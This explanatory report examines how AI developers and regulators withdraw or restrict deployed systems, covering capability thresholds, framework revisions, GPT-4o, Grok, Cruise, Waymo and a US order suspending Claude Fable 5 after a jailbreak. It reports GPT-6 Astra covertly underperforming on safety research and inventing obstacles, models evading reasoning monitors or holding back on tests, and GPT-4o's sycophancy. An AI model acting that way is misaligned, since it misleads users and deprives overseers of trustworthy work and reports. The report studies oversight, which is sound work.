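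Easy tests work well while models are weak, because a model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons. Once a model answers them all, the result is ambiguous, since it might still be unable to help an amateur with laboratory work. OpenAI deals with this by using a bright-line trigger for further scrutiny and leaving the decision about the capability threshold to judgment. It sets a score in advance on its automated tests, and a model that exceeds the score may have reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then considers the other evidence and can order deeper studies. OpenAI calls the resulting finding a "holistic judgment".

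A test result also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. A model may perform much better with a different prompt, further training or extra tools. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or generating several answers and choosing the best. It judged that there was a low risk of a substantial underestimate. A score can also be too high if the model has memorized similar problems, or too low if the model recognizes the test and holds back.

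Even a realistic experiment might not settle a case near the threshold. Suppose 30 volunteers attempt a harmless task that is as hard as making the weapon, and four succeed with the model's help. That is 13%, which is above Karnofsky's 10% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 31%. If the true success rate were 20%, twice the threshold, three or fewer volunteers would succeed in about one in eight such experiments, and the model would appear not to have crossed the threshold. With 300 volunteers and the same 13% rate, the interval would still just include 10%.

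The company therefore needs a rule for cases it can't settle. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. Karnofsky makes a similar recommendation for a model that does well on a limit eval. Since no harder practical test remains, the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

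This is a cautious rule for a release, where a false alarm usually leads to extra safeguards or a delay. It would be much more disruptive for models in use. Karnofsky thinks nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, so a company that withdrew every model it had some doubt about might eventually have no advanced models left to offer. A removal rule would have to specify how much doubt justifies withdrawing a model.

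In February 2026 Anthropic faced this problem with its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company concluded that the model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult". The assessment was also more subjective than Anthropic would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy didn't require one below the threshold. Writing the report early was much less disruptive than withdrawing the model, so it was an easy precaution to take when the result was in doubt.

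Anthropic has also noted that the definition of that threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it clarified the definition in April and revised it in July 2026. Under the July version, one way to cross the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate observed without it. If "effective scale" normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means growth of about 81-fold, because two years of progress would fit into one. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the acceleration and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

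The "then" half of a commitment can be equally vague. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". Two reviewers could agree to rate a model High and still disagree about whether it may stay in use.

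### Revising a commitment

Companies have often changed their commitments. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because testing every three months had forced its teams to choose frequent tests over thorough ones. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and a fixed list could miss new dangers or be too cautious.

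The same revision downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it would previously have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but after the revision it would trigger only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it originally set didn't require the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this unconditional commitment with a mix of plans, recommendations and promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic also found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. In April it clarified that it may pause a model even when the policy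 doesn't require it.

OpenAI's first framework rated dangers from "low" to "critical" and allowed deployment only if a model scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels, which had not affected how the company applied the framework. OpenAI also stopped rerunning the ability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now considered flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately. It removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. It also gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts may find more weaknesses, but they don't give staff practice in shutting a model down.

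Karnofsky expected many of these changes. The first commitments came out before anyone had much experience with them, and he compared the work to "experimenting and prototyping", in which many tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. If companies could never correct a bad threshold, they would have reason to promise as little as possible.

The people who revise a threshold also earn money from the models approaching it. One proposed remedy is the retroactive commitment, in which a company acts on the threshold it would have set several years ago. Back then the capability in question was hypothetical and no product depended on where the threshold was set, so the company had less reason to be lenient. The commitment also guards against gradual change, where each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and people come to accept a level of risk that would once have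 alarmed them.

Anthropic's revisions include examples for each side. A retroactive commitment would have kept the 2023 threshold for self-copying models and required strict safeguards at a level where Anthropic now thinks they are unnecessary. If Anthropic is right, that would have been a false alarm. In contrast, Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly by pointing to competition, and didn't argue that the dangerous abilities had turned out to be less dangerous. It already had rivals when it made the unconditional promise in 2023. A retroactive commitment would have held it to that promise unless it could show that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

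The proposal works best where a company wrote down its threshold. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so outsiders can check a new model against the 2023 wording. For abilities nobody considered at the time, the company would have to guess what it would have decided then, and it could easily guess in its own favor.

A more limited rule would let a company revise its thresholds for future models but hold each model already in use to the thresholds that applied at its release. The company could then learn from experience without changing a threshold just as a deployed model reached it. But a threshold later found to be too strict could still force the company to withdraw an older model that was acceptably safe.

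## Withdrawals decided on observed harm or misbehavior

In the best-documented withdrawals so far, companies and regulators responded to what a product had already done, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model might enable someone to do. Someone noticed bad behavior, and someone with authority then judged it serious enough to act on.

### A model that users liked too much

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

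OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision to release the update. The model did well on most of OpenAI's prepared tests, and ratings and usage from a small number of users suggested that they liked it. But some of the expert testers who spend time chatting with each new model thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

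The fault probably improved the numbers, because people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. A complaint limit like the 3% one in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario might never have been reached, because it would have relied on much the same ratings.

The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI staff watched usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman cited in Neowin's *OpenAI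 rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The faulty model was therefore in full use for about two days before the first correction and about four before the rollback finished.

The rollback caused users little disruption, since an earlier version was ready and few people could have come to depend on the new one in a weekend. OpenAI also promised to test future updates for sycophancy and to treat problems with traits such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the problems are hard to measure and users rate the update well.

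The case doesn't establish that OpenAI should always defer to uneasy testers. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and testers may have had doubts about some that turned out fine. As an invented example, suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31% chance of being bad. By the withdrawal inequality, OpenAI should hold it back if releasing a bad update would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as delaying a good one. A delay of a few weeks does so little harm that OpenAI should usually defer to the testers.

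### Grok's posts and images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X, so outsiders can see its failures as soon as the company can. Late on July 7, 2025, xAI changed the software behind the Grok account. The next day, the account praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and stopped the account's written replies after the change had been active for about 16 hours.

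xAI blamed old instructions that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. It removed the instructions, and Grok resumed replying on X within days. Grok's private chat service stayed available, which made sense if xAI was right that the fault lay in the account's instructions and not in the model.

Another withdrawal, in January 2026, was slower and less orderly. From late December, users on X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in little or no clothing. On January 9 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but did not remove it. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after. On January 14 X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

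Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1, on the condition that it could block Grok again if the abuse resumed. xAI could have removed image editing alone at any time, but the governments didn't control Grok's software, so they had to block the whole product, including uses that nobody objected to.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

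California's suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, depended partly on evidence the company held. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed video only up to the first stop, and the agency learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play all of it but had not pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

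The DMV received the full video, the most important evidence, on October 13. It suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, 11 days after receiving the video and 22 days after the accident. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country. Cruise still hadn't regained its California driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

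### Waymo's good record and its closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lost access to freeways in 2026 despite a good overall safety record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

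Waymo restricted freeway driving twice after its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it dealt with closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. The software failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the causes.

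A separate Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the May incidents and took another 20 days to reach a formal finding. Restricting first is sensible when a temporary restriction causes little disruption and the danger could recur at any time.

In US vehicle law, unlike in the EU AI Act, a "recall" commits the manufacturer to fixing a safety defect, and the cars may stay on the road in the meantime. Waymo's remedy was new software that recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began updating cars on June 16 and began resuming freeway operations on June 25. Freeway rides reopened to passengers on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

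The fix didn't last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

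On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The order became public on November 17. It didn't apply outside California, so cars with the same fault could have kept driving on freeways in other states, but within days Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it paused them to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

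Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that those on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. In May it had said that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that pace, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 36,000 construction zones. The rate on freeways was probably higher, since many of those zones must have been on city streets.

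The company's crash figures can be accurate and the DMV's alarm still justified. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody does not appear in the crash statistics, however close it came to a worker. Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public only since November 2025, with interruptions, so most of the 270 million miles probably came from other roads. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may not represent the current system well.

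Waymo's good safety record is still a strong reason to keep the withdrawal narrow. If human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile, as Waymo's 82% figure implies, then passengers who switch to human-driven cars face more danger, at least on city streets. A complete ban would have affected all of Waymo's rides, more than half a million a week. After the freeway ban, passengers could still take a slower Waymo route through the city.

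The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It hasn't set a date. To be 95% confident that the incident rate had fallen tenfold, Waymo would need about 1.1 million construction zones in a row without an incident, or some 109 days at 10,000 zones a day. Its driverless cars can't gather that evidence on freeways while the restriction applies, so the DMV will have to judge the fix largely from simulations and from tests with a specialist behind the wheel, which Waymo is continuing. By late November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes, but its only remedy so far was to keep them off freeways.

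### Misbehavior without a withdrawal

Waymo handled an earlier fault without taking its cars off the road. In late 2025 its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, and the city's school district asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 such incidents. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at those times or planned to, and whether it had a software fix.

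Waymo chose to fix the cars' software rather than withdraw them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated December 10, explains that cars that had stopped for a school bus would start moving again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. All the affected cars had received new software by then, 11 weeks after the first incident. The district had asked for a partial withdrawal of a few hours a day, which would have protected children while Waymo tested the fix but reduced the number of rides.

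In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared its performance on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

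The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), but OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

OpenAI investigated the behavior, published its findings, and continued to offer Astra models. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was its strongest public model at the start of December. OpenAI's response was defensible for most customers, who don't use the model for safety research. But a research team that trusted Astra's work could wrongly conclude that a promising safety method had failed. Restricting the model's use in safety research would have addressed this problem more directly than a general withdrawal.

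OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI had already reported that models of its class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A model can improve on the measures a company tracks while developing a fault they don't detect, much as GPT-4o did.

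### How the decisions compare

| Case | First signal | Time to action | Who decided | What they withdrew | What allowed a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, April 2025** | Testers' unease, then user feedback | About 2 days from full release to a new prompt, 4 to complete rollback | OpenAI | One update | Earlier version restored at once |
| **Grok, July 2025** | Hateful public posts | About 16 hours after the faulty change | xAI | Written replies on X | Removal of old instructions |
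| **Grok, January 2026** | Sexualized images of real people | About 2 weeks | xAI; national governments | Some image features; all of Grok in some countries | New safeguards and promises from X |
| **Cruise, October 2023** | A woman dragged under a car | 22 days | California DMV, then Cruise | All driverless cars | No return of driverless service in California |
| **Waymo, May 2026** | Seven cars in closed lanes | 1 day | Waymo's safety committee | Freeway driving | New software and procedures |
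| **Waymo, November 2026** | More closed-lane incidents from October | Up to 41 days; 6 after the Burlingame incident | California DMV, then Waymo | Driverless freeway driving | Proof of an effective fix, still outstanding |
| **Waymo school buses, 2025** | Cars passing stopped buses | 11 weeks from first incident to recall report | Waymo | Nothing; it updated the software | Not applicable |
| **GPT-6 Astra, November 2026** | Staff saw it abandon working solutions | Not applicable | OpenAI | Nothing; it published the findings | Not applicable |

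The companies that acted within a day or two could restrict a single function or restore an older version, and they didn't need anyone else's evidence or permission. Regulators were slower, partly because they had to get the facts from the company first.

When asking whether a fixed trigger would have done better, it is fairer to consider only triggers that someone could plausibly have written before the failure, because anyone can design a trigger to catch a failure they already know about.

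For GPT-4o, the obvious trigger was a limit on bad ratings, which would probably not have tripped. A limit on a sycophancy score could have stopped the release, but OpenAI would first have had to add a sycophancy test to its release process. Grok's posts in July 2025 would have been easier to catch because software that screens for hate speech is common. A limit on flagged posts would probably have tripped within hours. A limit on sexualized pictures of real people could likewise have stopped Grok's image editing in December. But xAI would have had to decide in advance that such pictures were unacceptable, and it did not forbid them for subscribers until mid-January.

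A rule that stops the fleet after any death would not have applied in the Cruise case, because the woman survived. A rule about serious injuries would have stopped the cars on October 2, three weeks before the DMV did. But that rule would also stop a large fleet repeatedly over crashes that other drivers caused. Another driver caused the first collision in this case, and it took an investigation to show that the robotaxi had made the injuries worse.

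For Waymo, any limit on injuries or crashes would have missed the problem. A rule that stopped freeway driving once three cars had entered closed lanes within 30 days would have been triggered on April 19 and May 18, in each case a day before Waymo's committee met. In the fall it would have been triggered by November 5 at the latest, six days before the DMV's order and four days before the last three incidents. After the spring incidents it was clear what to count, so the DMV or Waymo could have made this rule a condition of the return to freeways in the summer.

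A limit on illegal passes would very likely have stopped Waymo's cars during school-bus hours well before the nineteenth incident. A circuit breaker for Astra that relied on OpenAI's monitors would have missed most of the underperformance. A limit on the gap in work completed between matched tasks could have caught it, since Astra completed more than a third less when the work was framed as safety research. But researchers would have had to suspect this kind of behavior already to think of running that comparison.

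California has a fixed time limit for robotaxis to clear an emergency area. Under rules from April 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic request, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This limit is a bright line, but withdrawing cars that break it remains a matter of judgment. They "may be subject to permit restrictions or suspension", according to a DMV statement in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

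### The decisions nobody sees

These cases can't show how well judgment works in general, because outsiders hear about prominent withdrawals, such as the US order against Claude Fable 5, but rarely learn when executives discuss a fault and decide to leave a system running.

Suppose, with invented figures, that companies consider withdrawing 100 systems, 40 of which are dangerous. They withdraw ten of the dangerous systems and two of the safe ones, leaving 30 dangerous systems in use. The public sees only the 12 withdrawals, ten of them justified, and may conclude that executives judge well. A company that acts only in the most blatant cases will look even better, because almost all of its withdrawals will be justified.

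The same problem makes decisions look faster than they are. If companies act on three of five serious faults after 2, 4 and 20 days, and the other two remain unaddressed after 60 days, the average for the completed cases is about 9 days. Including the other two, at 60 days each so far, raises the average to at least 29 days.

Some withdrawals also go unnoticed. Sataua and Potter both describe November's freeway pause as Waymo's second of the year, but the summer recall report lists an earlier restriction on freeway driving, after the Phoenix incidents in April. Deciding not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, is a separate matter because the model has no users.

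The evidence is better where the law requires companies to report faults whether or not they withdraw anything. Waymo had to give NHTSA a dated account of its committees' decisions, and the agency published it along with Topka's letter about the school buses. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and Astra are also detailed, but OpenAI chose what to put in them. A company that handled a similar fault badly would have much less reason to publish an account of it.

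## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The US government acted against Claude Fable 5 before anyone had publicly shown that the model had caused harm. Officials had learned that researchers could get past some of its safeguards, and they had to judge how much danger that created. By contrast, California's DMV acted against Cruise and Waymo after a Cruise car had dragged a woman along the road and Waymo cars had driven into closed lanes.

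### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, and its safeguards included classifiers that Anthropic had deliberately set to block many probably harmless requests.

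According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. None found a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

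By June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but was also concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

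At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and it had given an earlier Mythos model to a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the report is accurate, the agency that checked Amazon's finding already favored restrictions.

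At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic. A source at the company told Axios that the officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

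### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. On June 12, Anthropic said the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

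Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests were sound, the order kept very little from foreign hackers as far as Amazon's finding was concerned.

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In a separate post, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White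 House to shut down*).

Other officials were harsher. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one who blamed the company's "recklessness". *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes another who described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". It also reports that officials were baffled that Amodei, who had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, wouldn't take the model down over a known weakness.

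People close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. They said it had asked what the threat was in order to address it, but had received only a deadline.

The two accounts agree more than their wording suggests. Anthropic did decline to withdraw the models voluntarily, since Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow and the company kept both models online until the letter arrived. It is unclear whether Anthropic also declined to repair them. A repair within 90 minutes was hardly realistic, because the improved classifier wasn't ready for release until the end of the month, although the negotiations may have caused some of that delay.

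The more important disagreement is about how much the jailbreak exposed. The NSA's reported conclusion suggests that an attacker could remove the safeguards altogether, while Anthropic described access to one borderline behavior. The eventual remedy fits Anthropic's account better, because a classifier aimed mainly at one technique would have done little if anyone could remove all the safeguards. But officials also obtained promises from the company, so their decision to lift the controls doesn't prove that they accepted its technical argument.

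Nolan also mentions Semafor's claim that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Such use would have made the danger much more urgent, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Although this is Anthropic's summary, and strong safeguards can still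 have a serious gap, the finding is awkward for a government that had just treated the old safeguards as inadequate.

### A bright line that Anthropic couldn't check

The trigger was judgment-based. Nobody had written down beforehand what kind of jailbreak would lead to a withdrawal, and Lutnick decided within about a day of Jassy's call. Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order and said the law didn't require it. But the order itself set a bright-line rule based on whether someone was a "foreign person". Anthropic needed a license to give access to anyone who was.

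Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules don't define citizens and lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons. A clerk with the right documents could apply that distinction, but Anthropic didn't have the documents and had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The information that an online service normally holds is poor evidence of a user's nationality. A network address indicates where someone is connecting from, so relying on it would misclassify both an American on vacation in France and a French tourist in Boston. Payment cards have the same weakness. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the developer may not know who they are.

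Even a good identity check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 million foreign persons try to use the model and a document check turns away 99.9% of them. The remaining 40,000 would still get access, and the government could treat each case as an unlicensed export. The order also took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build such a check. Like a fail-closed system, which denies access when a check can't be completed, it blocked all users, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

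Officials may not have minded that the nationality condition took both models completely offline, since they had asked for that a few hours earlier. But the condition was very broad as a way to keep the models from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic already barred access from China, and the order also covered British hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to apply for individually validated licenses, but this was also impractical because the procedure was designed for particular exports rather than a service with a vast number of users. Anthropic could realistically restore Fable 5 only by persuading the government to change or withdraw the order.

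The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely wasn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order treated remote use of a model as an export, and it relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries to restrict access worldwide. On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to strike the order down. Legion had lost access because it employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

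### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14 and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. The first change came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and allowed some organizations to use Mythos 5 again.

Under the new terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to those organizations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026).

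This condition was much easier to apply because Anthropic could check a customer's account against the list without knowing the user's nationality. It also meant that the model with fewer safeguards returned first, while the public version stayed off. That makes sense if the government trusted the listed organizations more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model had been in public use for less than four days and offline for more than 18.

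| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | What Anthropic had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 9–12** | The public | Trusted partners | Its own access rules |
| **From June 12, on paper** | US citizens and lawful residents | Trusted partners, without their foreign staff | Each user's nationality |
| **From June 12, in practice** | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| **From June 26** | Nobody | Listed US organizations, including foreign staff | Whether the customer was on the list |
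| **From July 1** | The public | Listed US organizations, with more to follow | Its own access rules |

The model's return depended partly on the improved classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against a known attack, but it isn't evidence about other jailbreaks. Even a 1% failure rate would give an attacker who made 100 independent attempts about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also has other defenses, including a search for patterns of misuse.

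The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a rate, but misuse is probably so rare that most blocked requests are harmless. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the programmers affected get a weaker answer instead of none, a far smaller loss than having no access to Fable 5.

According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

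Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government never explained how much weight it gave to the classifier and how much to the commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted on the day the controls were lifted that it wasn't clear which changes had led officials to withdraw them.

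### No published standard

Other developers would have learned little from the episode about when the government might suspend their models. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos, and that any model that matched or exceeded it would have to go through the government before release. This is a sort of capability threshold, but the official didn't specify how to measure it. It also doesn't establish how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension.

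Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing standards on June 18. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the government had tested other models the same way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* likewise urged Commerce to publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would end the order.

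The government published no general standard for suspending a model or allowing its return. By contrast, when the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, it stated publicly what the company's cars would have to demonstrate. Kessler told the House committee in July that more rules on releasing advanced models would probably follow. Kessler also cited a June 2 executive order that invites developers to share models with the government before release. That process is voluntary, but Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it.

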